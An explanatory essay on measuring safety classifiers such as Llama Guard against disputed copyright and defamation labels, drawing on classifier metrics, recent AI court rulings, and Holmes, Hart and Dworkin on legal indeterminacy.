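# Measuring the accuracy of safety classifiers when the law behind the labels is disputed

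## How classifiers for legal harms are built and scored

A safety classifier is a model that predicts whether a prompt or an AI output breaks a stated rule, often with a probability. Companies use these classifiers to check users' messages to a chatbot, the chatbot's replies before they are sent, or both. Most of the rules cover subjects like violence, weapons, sexual content and self-harm. Some cover legal wrongs against a particular person or company, where an output infringes copyright or other intellectual property, or defames someone, roughly by stating a damaging falsehood about them.

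Developers score classifiers on these legal rules as they do on all the others. They collect examples, label them, and count how often the classifier's answer matches the label. This works well when the labels are undisputed, but lawyers, judges and juries often disagree about copyright and defamation. What the score means then depends on where the labels came from.

### What the classifier reads and returns

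Meta's Llama Guard models are a convenient example because Meta also publishes the rules they apply. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version, a fine-tuned general language model. Its input has four parts: a numbered list of categories describing what is safe and unsafe in each, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's response, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the categories violated. The probability it gives to "unsafe" as the first word is the score. A developer picks a threshold, say 0.5, and the classifier flags everything that scores above it.

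The first version of Llama Guard had six categories, which did not include defamation or intellectual property. Meta later adopted a longer list from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that publishes AI benchmarks. According to the *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card, category S5, Defamation, covers responses that are "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation". Category S8, Intellectual Property, covers responses that "may violate the intellectual property rights of any third party". Llama Guard 4 keeps both wordings.

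*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the MLCommons hazard list used for the first full version of the consortium's safety benchmark. Its intellectual property entry describes unacceptable responses as ones that "may violate" rights, while the entry for every other hazard uses "will". This difference in wording can change a label. Suppose a chatbot writes a story that follows the plot and some of the phrasing of a novel, and a copyright lawyer puts the chance that a court would find infringement at 30%. The lawyer could reasonably label the story positive under "may violate", but would probably label it negative under "violates". The paper gives no figure for how likely a violation has to be. And although "may" favours a positive label in uncertain cases, the paper's guidance to annotators leans towards treating truly ambiguous content as benign.

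People who reuse the list do not always keep the "may". The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI, restates the hazard as responses that "violate" intellectual property rights. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, describes content that "infringes". A classifier that scores well on labels made under one wording may score badly on labels made under another.

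The defamation entry poses a different problem because the classifier receives only the conversation. If a chatbot writes that a named accountant went to prison for fraud, nothing in the text shows whether this is true. Meta concedes that defamation and intellectual property may require "factual, up-to-date knowledge", and recommends more complex systems where these harms matter most. The MLCommons version also allows damaging statements about living people that appear to be true. Annotators must still label accusations that nobody can check, which are neither verifiably false nor apparently true.

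### The confusion matrix and its measures

Take 100 chatbot outputs. Each has a reference label, meaning the answer against which a developer scores the classifier, whoever supplied it. Ten are positive (the output breaks the rule) and 90 are negative. A confusion matrix counts the four possible combinations of label and classifier answer:

| | Reference label positive | Reference label negative | Total |
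|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The usual measures all come from these counts.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged items whose reference label is positive | 8/12 = 67% |
| Recall | Share of items with a positive reference label that the classifier flags | 8/10 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of items with a negative reference label that the classifier leaves unflagged | 86/90 = 96% |
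| Prevalence | Share of all items that are positive | 10/100 = 10% |
| Accuracy | Share of all items where classifier and label match | 94/100 = 94% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.73 |

Some developers report the false positive rate, which is 100% minus specificity, or about 4% here. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when positives are rare. A classifier that never flagged anything would still be 90% accurate on these outputs, with a recall of zero. F1 avoids this problem by ignoring the 86 true negatives.

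Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of a classifier's F1 scores for each class. If the classes are the 13 hazards that Llama Guard takes from MLCommons, defamation counts as much as violent crime, however few defamation examples the test contains. A classifier can still have a high macro-F1 when it does badly on one class. For example, an F1 of 0.9 on twelve hazards and 0.2 on defamation gives a macro-F1 of about 0.85.

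Lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag more outputs, so recall rises or stays the same and precision usually falls. Precision also depends on prevalence. If recall and specificity stay the same as in the example but only 10 outputs in 1,000 are positive, the classifier still catches 8 of them but also flags 44 of the 990 negatives, and precision drops from 67% to 15%. Precision measured on a test set with many violations is therefore a poor estimate of precision in ordinary use.

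### Measuring agreement between raters

Before trusting labels, developers often check whether the people who made them agree with one another. Raw agreement has the same weakness as accuracy, because two raters who both answer "no" nearly every time will agree nearly every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 outputs as infringing. If they agree on 6 of these and on the 86 that neither marked, observed agreement is 0.92. If each had assigned 10 positive labels at random, both would mark a given output with probability 0.1 × 0.1 and neither would with probability 0.9 × 0.9, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. If each rater had marked half the outputs as infringing, chance agreement would be 0.5 and the same observed agreement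 would give a kappa of 0.84.

*MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that read both images and text, compared labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o with those of 35 human annotators. Kappa for whether a response was relevant was only 0.63 despite high raw agreement, because most responses were relevant.

### Where gold labels come from

A gold label is the single label per item that developers treat as correct. It traditionally comes from a majority vote among a few people. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes three to five raters per example as standard and reports on research that found this is often too few.

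MLCommons followed the recipe in 2024. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, used Llama Guard to judge 560,170 chatbot responses and then checked it on 1,320 of them. Three trained annotators labeled each response independently, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 85.4% of the items, and the average kappa was 0.79. Against these gold labels, Llama Guard did as follows:

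| | Gold label unsafe | Gold label not unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 358 | 302 |
| Not flagged | 88 | 572 |

Llama Guard was 70.4% accurate on the sample, with 54% precision and 80% recall. The sample overstates recall because Llama Guard had flagged half of the responses in it, compared with only 4.8% of the full set. Applying the same error rates to all 560,170 responses gives a recall of roughly 17%, because Llama Guard would have missed 13% of the half a million unflagged responses, or some 71,000. This estimate is rough because the sample drew about evenly on each hazard and chatbot instead of following their true proportions. Vidgen and colleagues reweighted accuracy in a similar way, which raised it to about 85%, and judged Llama Guard good enough for a preliminary benchmark.

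The high agreement among annotators is not evidence that they would agree on legal harms. The working group wrote the test prompts to be clear-cut, and the annotators reported that labeling them was relatively straightforward. The seven hazards tested did not include defamation or intellectual property.

Many newer datasets use a language model to label items and people to check the labels. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, used GPT-4o to judge responses. Eighteen bilingual annotators then checked a 5% sample, with a senior reviewer settling the final labels, and the average kappa between GPT-4o and the humans was 0.64. *BabelSafe* (2026) also used a language model to generate labels, and showed each sampled item and the relevant rule to ten annotators. Individual annotators matched the dataset label 72.6% of the time on responses deliberately written to fall near a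 rule's boundary. The project screened annotators for their language and their approval rate on earlier work, and paid them $12 an hour.

Labeling can involve even less human judgment. In the synthetic pipeline behind *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open safety classifier, the developers first choose a category, and a model then writes an example to fit it. The label therefore records what the model was told to write. This may be accurate enough for a request to build a weapon, but a model told to write a defamatory sentence may well produce one that a court would treat as opinion.

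### How AILuminate checks its evaluator

AILuminate, the full benchmark that followed v0.5, does cover both legal harms. It sends a chatbot 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, and an automated evaluator made up of several safety classifiers decides which responses violate the rules. MLCommons keeps the evaluator's exact makeup secret so that chatbot developers cannot use it to game the test. The chatbot's score is the percentage of violating responses, and its grade depends mostly on how that percentage compares with a reference system's. A rate between half and one and a half times the reference rate earns "Good", and three times or more earns "Poor".

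MLCommons hired two companies to label sampled pairs of prompts and responses for tuning the evaluator. Three raters judged each pair, and a simple majority decided the label. Ghosh and colleagues do not mention any legal training among the raters. For suicide and self-harm, however, MLCommons commissioned a separate study in which psychiatric experts at Stanford annotated responses to catch what an average annotator may miss.

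The raters also did not have to say which hazard a response fell under, only whether it was unacceptable under any of them. Their labels therefore cannot show how well the evaluator recognizes defamation in particular. AILuminate publishes grades by hazard, but it assigns each violation to the hazard of the prompt. If a chatbot answers a defamation prompt with a response that contains no defamation but helps someone commit fraud, the response still counts against the chatbot's defamation grade.

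Ghosh and colleagues regard evaluator error as the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and express it as an error band around each chatbot's score. The upper end of the band allows for violations the evaluator missed, and the lower end for acceptable responses it wrongly counted as violations. They designed the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, accepting many false alarms, so the raw percentage probably overstates how often a chatbot breaks the rules. The same bias affects the reference system, which reduces the effect on grades, but a band can still span several grades.

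The band shows how far the evaluator departs from the labels, which are assumed to be correct. It does not reflect doubt about those labels, so it would be equally wide whether the raters had been unanimous or had split two to one on every defamation item.

Version 1.1 added French and kept the 12 hazards, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. A companion benchmark on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, came out in October 2025 with error rates for its evaluator. The evaluator marked 17.1% of violating responses as safe and 29.7% of acceptable ones as unsafe. If those rates held for a chatbot that gave violating responses 5% of the time, the evaluator would flag about 32% of its responses as unsafe. MLCommons calls the error rates "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

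### What current comparisons publish

Developers' own figures vary a lot with the test. On an internal test set of English responses, Meta reports a precision of 94.7%, a recall of 93.1% and an F1 of 93.9% for Llama Guard 3. The Llama Guard 4 card hosted by NVIDIA lists a recall of 69%, a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61% for the newer model in English, also from an in-house test. That F1 is listed as eight points above Llama Guard 3's, so the older model scored only about 53% on this test. The Llama Guard 4 figures are equally weighted averages over 13 hazards, including defamation and intellectual property, but the card gives no separate score for either.

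Scores in independent comparisons also depend on who labeled the data. In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), the F1 of Llama Guard 4 on English prompts ranges from 51.3 on one public dataset to 98.0 on another. Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers from Alibaba, has a middle verdict of "controversial", which the "strict" setting counts as unsafe and the "loose" setting counts as safe. Its largest version scores higher with the loose setting on ToxicChat (82.8 against 68.9) but higher with the strict setting on Aegis (91.4 against 76.0). The people who labeled the two datasets seem to have drawn the line between safe and unsafe in different places. Inan and colleagues had warned in 2023 that each test set follows its own rules.

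Most of the 2026 comparisons do not report results for legal harms separately. *RealGuard* (2026) reports by task and dataset, and gives Llama Guard 4 a recall of 52.5% on harmful responses. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) includes a breakdown by language. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, on which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis worked with NVIDIA, gives average F1, recall and specificity over 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. It scored only prompts, although a chatbot's infringement or defamation occurs in its responses. The firm wrote a policy for classifiers that accept custom rules, and it lists neither infringement nor defamation. One NVIDIA classifier in the comparison has a category for copyright, trademark and plagiarism, but Artificial Analysis reduced every answer to safe or unsafe before scoring.

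None of these breakdowns includes a score for defamation or intellectual property. Scoring by category is clearly practical, since *CHILLGuard* (2026) reports an F1 score for every narrow category of harm in its Chinese test set. But a defamation score would be only as reliable as its labels. If a developer reported 80% recall on defamation, that would mean the classifier had caught four in five of the outputs that someone had labeled defamatory. A reader would still need to know who labeled them and what entitled that person to decide which outputs were defamatory.

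## Where copyright and defamation law leave room for disagreement

Copyright infringement and defamation each have several elements, and a claim fails if any one of them is missing. A lawyer who labels an output must therefore answer several questions, and two lawyers can agree on nearly all of them and still give opposite labels. Two invented outputs help show which questions cause the disagreement.

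In one example, a user asks a chatbot for a fantasy tale about a mapmaker, and the 900-word result resembles a 2015 novel. In both, an orphaned mapmaker discovers that the islands on her charts move at night, and her brother betrays her to the harbor governor. She takes revenge by drawing an island that does not exist and luring him out to sea to find it. Three sentences in the chatbot's story are almost identical to sentences in the novel.

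In the other example, a user asks a chatbot whether Dr. Ines Varrow of Cleveland is a good choice for a hip replacement. The chatbot answers, "I'd look elsewhere. Dr. Varrow is a butcher, and her hospital suspended her in 2021 after two patients died."

### Ownership and copying

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) explains that under US law, an output can infringe only if it copies protected expression and no exception applies. Whoever sues must also own the copyright. Paperwork normally settles ownership, but a labeler usually sees only the story. The novelist may have sold the rights, or the publisher may have licensed the book to the chatbot's developer. If the novel dated from 1915, its US copyright would have expired and anyone could retell it.

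A writer who comes up with the same plot independently has not copied it, so the novelist also has to show that there was access to the book. The developer may have trained the model on it, or the user may have pasted parts of it into the prompt. Haviv and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* from a model by prompting it with text from the book. Three nearly identical sentences make coincidence unlikely, but a labeler who has never read the novel will not notice them.

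### Substantial similarity

Substantial similarity is the US test of whether a work takes enough protected expression from another to infringe its copyright. Courts first filter out what copyright does not protect, such as facts, ideas and stock elements of a genre. They would exclude the orphaned heroine and the sea voyage. The moving islands are harder to classify, because one lawyer could call them an idea that anyone may use and another could call them part of the novel's distinctive plot. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, note that judges differ on which elements count as expression and do not apply the tests consistently.

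The scope of protection depends on how much remains after filtering. Haviv and colleagues give news articles as an example of "thin" protection, which covers only literal or near-literal copying. Novels get "thick" protection, so even a thorough rewording can infringe if it reproduces distinctive characters, relationships or narrative structure. The mapmaker story could therefore infringe even without the three shared sentences.

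In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, a copyright plaintiff must pass two tests of similarity. *Ninth Circuit dispensing with intrinsic copyright infringement test* (IPKat, 2026) defines both. The extrinsic test requires objective similarities in the works' protected elements. The intrinsic test requires an ordinary reasonable observer to find the works' "total concept and feel" substantially similar. The jury applies the intrinsic test, but judges can apply the extrinsic test before trial. In a January 2026 case about *Top Gun*, the Ninth Circuit strictly filtered out unprotected elements when applying the extrinsic test, according to IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* (2026).

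On the same day, the Ninth Circuit decided *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), in which the outcome depended on the intrinsic test. The tattoo artist Kat Von D had traced Jeffrey Sedlik's photograph of Miles Davis and reproduced it as a photorealistic tattoo, as Haug Partners recount in *Intrinsic Test Called into Question as Ninth Circuit Affirms Jury Verdict*. The jury nevertheless found that the two images did not share a similar concept and feel. Three judges upheld the verdict because precedent did not let them replace the jurors' impression with their own.

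Two of the three judges also criticized the test. Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test* quotes Judge Anthony Johnstone as calling it "an understatement to say that the tattoo is substantially similar" to the photograph. According to Morgan Lewis's *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026), Johnstone also pointed out that defendants can often win an appeal on the extrinsic test, while plaintiffs have almost no way to challenge a jury's finding of no intrinsic similarity. The full Ninth Circuit could overrule the precedent, but it reheard only 15 cases in 2025.

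A lawyer labeling the mapmaker story can give reasons for a view on the extrinsic test, but for the intrinsic test the lawyer has to predict how the story would strike a group of laypeople. The tattoo verdict suggests that an expert's impression may be a poor guide to theirs.

### Fair use

A substantially similar output is still lawful if it is fair use. Judges weigh four factors, case by case:

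| Factor | Applied to the mapmaker story |
|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | A parody would have a stronger case than an e-book for sale |
| Nature of the original | Novels are highly creative, which favors the novelist |
| Amount taken | Only three sentences, but most of the plot |
| Effect on the original's market | Few people would read 900 words in place of the novel, but the story might compete with authorized spin-offs |

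No formula sets the weight of each factor, so two lawyers could fill in this table the same way and reach different conclusions. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) also point out in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* that whether an output is fair use can depend on how the developer assembled the training data.

### The elements of defamation

Defamation law in the US varies by state. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) lists five elements for Delaware: the statement is defamatory, someone other than the plaintiff received it, it refers to the plaintiff, the recipient understood that it was defamatory, and it caused injury. Fault also matters, as does whether the statement is factual and whether it is false.

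Many readers would take the chatbot's phrase "suspended her after two patients died" to imply that Dr. Varrow caused the deaths, though it does not state this. A careful lawyer could argue that the sentence only gives the order of events.

**Reference.** A name, a city and a specialty usually identify one person. If Cleveland has two surgeons named Ines Varrow, lawyers may disagree about which one readers would think of.

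A statement that no reasonable reader would take as fact is not defamatory. AEI, a Washington think tank, gives the example of the preacher Jerry Falwell, who lost a libel claim over a magazine parody because the jury thought nobody would believe it. Calling a doctor a "butcher" is probably just an insult on its own, but next to a sentence about dead patients, it could be read as a factual charge of incompetence.

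**Falsity.** Only the hospital's records can show whether it suspended her. Even if they show that it suspended her for a week in 2022 after one death, lawyers could still disagree about whether the chatbot's version is close enough to the truth.

States differ on what harm a defamation plaintiff must prove. Delaware lets plaintiffs sue over certain kinds of statement without proving financial loss. Tennessee courts do not presume damages, but they accept evidence of humiliation or emotional distress.

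To establish fault, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private individuals usually need to show only negligence. Dr. Varrow is probably a private individual, but she might not be if she hosts a popular television show. Fault also depends on what the developer knew. If she wrote to the company last month to correct the error and it did nothing, her case is stronger now, even though the chatbot's words haven't changed.

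Meta's defamation category for Llama Guard does not mention fault, so a labeler could apply it correctly and mark an output positive even though a court would hold nobody liable for it.

### Rulings on AI outputs

*Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case, arose after the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that the claim was false and never published it.

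In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes the three grounds for the ruling as independent. A reader in Riehl's position would not have thought the output stated "actual facts", because Riehl had seen ChatGPT's disclaimers and knew from experience that it invents things. Walters had not shown negligence or actual malice. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

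Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …", according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. He argued that a few disclaimers should not be enough to escape liability. In his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman had little sympathy for Walters but agreed that the effect of disclaimers matters a lot. If they are enough, he wrote, such lawsuits are "moot". He thought the case too weak to teach much about others. Someone choosing a surgeon may well have less reason than Riehl to doubt the chatbot, so the ruling does not settle whether the claim about Dr. Varrow is defamatory.

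A Delaware court took up some of the same issues in July 2026. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 outputs, including false reports that he had a criminal record and that women had accused him of sexual assault. Google relied on *Walters* and its own disclaimers, and did not argue that the outputs were true. Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case because she had no evidence of which disclaimers users had seen, and because Delaware law does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement. Starbuck's allegation that he had warned Google's legal department before the outputs appeared also supported his claim of actual malice.

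The standard was low, because a Delaware complaint survives if success is "reasonably conceivable". Adams took no position on whether an AI output can be defamatory, which Google had assumed for the sake of its motion. She also left the effect of disclaimers for later and did not decide whose knowledge counts as Google's when no employee wrote the words. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck dropped a similar case against Meta.

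The closest precedent for the mapmaker story is an October 2025 ruling by a federal court in New York. Authors had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's summaries of their books, including George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. Judge Sidney Stein held that a reasonable jury could find the summary of Martin's novel substantially similar to the original, according to *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). *Authors Class Action Lawsuit Against OpenAI Moves Forward* (Publishers Weekly) reports that he reached the same conclusion about ChatGPT's outlines for sequels.

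According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), OpenAI compared these outputs to summaries of news articles, which Judge Stein had earlier found not substantially similar to the originals. The difference between thick and thin protection could explain both results. Stein expressly gave no view on fair use, so even if a jury found the outputs similar, that would not settle whether they infringe.

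In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, which a Munich court decided in November 2025, similarity was much less of a problem because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs largely word for word after simple prompts. The court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for these outputs because the company had chosen the training data and built the models, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*.

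According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court held that storing the lyrics in the parameters of OpenAI's model was itself a reproduction, and that the EU's exception for text and data mining did not cover it. Haviv and colleagues dispute the technical reasoning behind the first point, arguing that being able to extract a text does not prove that the model contains a copy. The court dismissed a separate claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

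The judgment is not final, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. Because the lyrics were nearly verbatim, the appeal decision may offer little guidance on outputs like the mapmaker story, which borrow a plot but little of the original wording.

### Four causes of disagreement

Lawyers may disagree about an output because they lack facts, because the legal standard is vague, because jurisdictions have different rules, or because one of them has made a mistake. The first three causes affect different steps of the tests:

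| Step | Main cause of disagreement | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Missing facts | Copyright and license records |
| Copying | Missing facts | Training data and the full conversation |
| Substantial similarity | Vague standard | A verdict on the two texts |
| Fair use | Vague standard, missing facts | A ruling, though facts about the use and the market would help |
| Meaning | Vague standard | A ruling |
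| Reference | Missing facts | Knowing who else fits the description |
| Fact or opinion | Vague standard | A ruling |
| Falsity | Missing facts | Hospital records |
| Harm | Different rules | Choosing which state's law applies |
| Fault | Missing facts, vague standard | The developer's records, then a ruling on whether it took enough care |

In principle, more information resolves disagreements about missing facts. A developer could give labelers the novel, the license and the hospital's records. But a classifier that reads only the conversation would still lack those facts, so its score would partly reflect how well it guesses them.

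When jurisdictions conflict, a developer can tell labelers which law to apply, but the choice can change the whole analysis. EU law has no general fair use defense. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) lists the defined exceptions that EU law has instead, such as parody, pastiche and quotation. In defamation, English law makes the defendant prove that a statement is true, whereas US plaintiffs often have to prove that it is false. If nobody could establish whether the hospital suspended Dr. Varrow, she might win on this point in London and lose in Cleveland. Because chatbots have users in both places, a single label per output may be wrong in one of them.

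Mistakes are common even in careful work. In *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY*, the law firm Saul Ewing wrote that Judge Stein had found ChatGPT's outputs substantially similar to the authors' works. He had found only that a jury could reach that conclusion. A labeler who relied on this summary might mark the *Game of Thrones* output as infringing, then change the label after reading the ruling. A label is an error if the labeler would withdraw it on careful review, and such a review is often enough to fix it.

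Vague standards cause a different kind of disagreement. Suppose two lawyers have the novel, the license records and the training data, apply the same circuit's law, and have checked their work. One may still think the mapmaker story takes too much of the novel's plot, while the other thinks it takes only ideas. If both would stand by their labels, this is reasonable disagreement, and more information about the story will not resolve it.

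## What could count as the correct label

Two lawyers who give the mapmaker story opposite labels could both be right. One may mean that the story infringes under her reading of copyright law, and the other that the novelist would probably lose in front of a jury. Before measuring a classifier's accuracy, a developer has to decide what a positive label means, and there are at least five candidates.

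| A positive label means that | Who can supply it | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The output is unlawful | Lawyers and judges, but only as an opinion | A better legal argument |
| A court would hold it unlawful | A court for the few outputs that reach one, forecasters for the rest | A judgment the other way |
| Most qualified experts think it unlawful | A survey of experts | A larger or better-chosen survey |
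| It breaks a written company policy | Trained labelers, with the policy's author settling doubts | The wording of the policy |
| Its legal risk is above a stated level | Lawyers who estimate the odds | The lawyers' record over many cases, but no single result |

The meaning of precision and recall depends on what the label means. If a positive label means "unlawful", precision is the share of flagged outputs that are unlawful, and recall is the share of unlawful outputs that the classifier flags. Most readers would probably understand "90% precision on copyright" this way, although this reading makes the claim hardest to check.

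If the label records what a court would hold, precision is the share of flagged outputs that a court would find unlawful, and recall is the share of unlawful outputs that the classifier flags. If the label records the majority view of experts, precision and recall measure how well the classifier reproduces that view, so it could score 100% while repeating every mistake the experts make. If the label is based on a company policy, they measure how well the classifier finds violations of that policy, and a classifier with a perfect score could still miss most infringements if the policy is badly written. If the label marks outputs with more than a 20% risk of being found unlawful, precision is the share of flagged outputs above that threshold, and recall is the share of outputs above it that the classifier flags. Flagging an output with a 30% risk would then be correct even though a court would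 probably find it lawful.

### One classifier, three precisions

The classifier's score depends on what "correct label" means, even when nobody disagrees about any of the outputs. Suppose a panel of copyright lawyers agrees on how likely a US court would be to find each of ten chatbot outputs infringing. The company's policy forbids repeating 25 or more consecutive words from a work still in copyright. The classifier flags five of the ten.

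| Output | Chance of infringement | Breaks the policy | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full lyrics of a current hit song | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| Two pages of a 2019 thriller, word for word | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Sequel to a recent film, using its characters | 60% | No | Yes |
| The mapmaker story | 30% | No | Yes |
| Poem that borrows one line from a song | 10% | No | Yes |
| Detailed summary of a new novel | 35% | No | No |
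| Book review with a 40-word quotation | 3% | Yes | No |
| Summary of a news article | 3% | No | No |
| Pancake recipe | 1% | No | No |
| Sonnet about the sea | 1% | No | No |

Here is how the classifier does under three of the five meanings:

| A positive label means that | Positive outputs | Of these, flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court would hold it unlawful (chance above 50%) | 3 | 3 | 3/5 = 60% | 3/3 = 100% |
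| It breaks the policy | 3 | 2 | 2/5 = 40% | 2/3 = 67% |
| Its legal risk is above 20% | 5 | 4 | 4/5 = 80% | 4/5 = 80% |

Flagging the film sequel is a false alarm under the policy, because the sequel's wording is new, but a court would probably find it infringing. The book review breaks the policy, although almost no court would object to it. Flagging the mapmaker story is correct only if the label is about risk. The court labels are only the best available guesses, since the developer would have a 40% chance of winning a case about the sequel.

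### When a court supplies the label

Lawyers have long been tempted to treat the court's answer as the correct one. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, gave the classic argument in *The Path of the Law* (1897). People pay lawyers, he wrote, to find out when the courts will use state power against them. He advised law students to look at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares nothing for ethics but wants to avoid jail and damages. Such a man wants "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact", which is all Holmes meant by "the law".

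On this view, "unlawful" and "a court would hold it unlawful" are the same label. Anyone who knows what courts would do with the mapmaker story already knows whether it infringes. This suits a company's lawyers, because the company mostly wants to know whether it will have to pay. Holmes also objected to blaming dissenting judges as if they were not "doing their sums right". He thought judges decide by weighing competing policies, often without realizing it. So a labeler who disagrees with the majority has not necessarily made a mistake.

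A judge cannot use Holmes's definition, however, because she would have to predict her own decision. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised this objection in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), and compared courts to the scorer in a game. Without an official scorer, players apply the scoring rule themselves. An official scorer's rulings are final, but his job is still to apply the same rule, and he can get it wrong, for example by recording a run when the batsman never moved.

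Hart contrasted this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. In that game the scorer could never be mistaken, and the players could only predict his rulings. Hart thought real courts are like ordinary scorers, whose rulings are final but not infallible.

In the tattoo case, the jury found no similarity between the tattoo and the photograph, and that finding stood although one appeal judge plainly disagreed with it. If a chatbot had produced the tattoo's image, a label based on what the court held would be negative, but one based on the law itself would be positive if the jury was wrong. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) takes a similar view of discrimination law. It accepts that "courts can operate as an oracle", but not that case law is always ground truth (labels known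 to be correct).

A label about what "a court" would hold also has to specify which court. At the European Court of Human Rights, a Chamber of seven judges decides most cases, and a Grand Chamber of 17 has the final word on the few that reach it. In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, Steging and Zbiegień (2025) trained a model to predict the outcomes of the Court's fair-trial cases from their facts, following the usual practice of treating Chamber decisions as correct labels. The model's Matthews correlation coefficient, on a scale from −100 to 100 where 0 is no better than chance, averaged 14 against later Chamber rulings and −5 against Grand Chamber rulings. The test included only 34 Grand Chamber rulings, so this gap could easily be due to chance.

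Steging and Zbiegień trained further versions of the model with eight other ways of constructing the labels. For one case, the average prediction of a violation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.93 when a single judge's vote for a violation was enough for a positive label, and 0.02 when the researchers kept only unanimous Chamber cases. They found nothing unusual about the case that would explain the difference.

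A label is called indeterminate when nobody can know the outcome because the case settled or nobody appealed. Nearly every chatbot output has this problem, since hardly anyone sues over one. Legal indeterminacy is a separate problem, in which the law itself does not lead to a single answer.

### Whether every output has a correct answer

Hart believed that some legal questions have no single answer until a court chooses one. His example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. In a 1958 passage quoted in Harvard's *Legal Theory*, he distinguished a rule's "core of settled meaning" from its "penumbra of debatable cases".

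Hart called this feature of rules open texture, and did not think that better drafting could remove it. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. For example, they have not decided whether quiet in the park matters more than children's fun. A court that rules on the toy car has to make that choice, and its decision can be reasonable without being the only correct one. Until a court rules, a lawyer can often offer only a "guarded prediction".

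The word-for-word lyrics are in the core of copyright law, and the mapmaker story is in the penumbra. A developer who agrees with Hart could label the lyrics unlawful, but would need a different kind of label for the story, such as a forecast. The developer would also need to decide where the core ends, which lawyers may dispute.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that even hard cases nearly always have right answers. In *No Right Answer?* (1978), he imagines a law that makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and the community is deeply divided over whether that is sacrilegious. Many lawyers would conclude that the question has no right answer, but Dworkin thought they tacitly assume that a legal claim can be true only if no one who knows the facts could rationally deny it.

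To show why he rejected the assumption, Dworkin described a group of readers who debate things that Dickens left out of *David Copperfield*, such as whether David had an affair with his friend Steerforth. They accept whichever answer better explains what Dickens did write. Nobody can prove an answer, and competent readers sometimes disagree, but they have reasons for their views and can recognize good arguments on the other side. Dworkin thought legal argument works similarly. In his view, a legal claim is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it more strongly than it supports the opposite claim. The best justification has to fit past decisions and, if several fit equally well, has to be morally superior to the others. Because either fit or morality can break a tie, he expected cases without a right answer to be "extremely rare" in the United States and Britain.

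If Dworkin is right, a majority label can be wrong. Seven of nine lawyers could vote that the mapmaker story infringes and be mistaken. Surveying 900 lawyers would give a better estimate of professional opinion but might not bring the label closer to the truth. When lawyers reasonably disagree, someone would nearly always be mistaken, even though neither side would withdraw its label after careful review.

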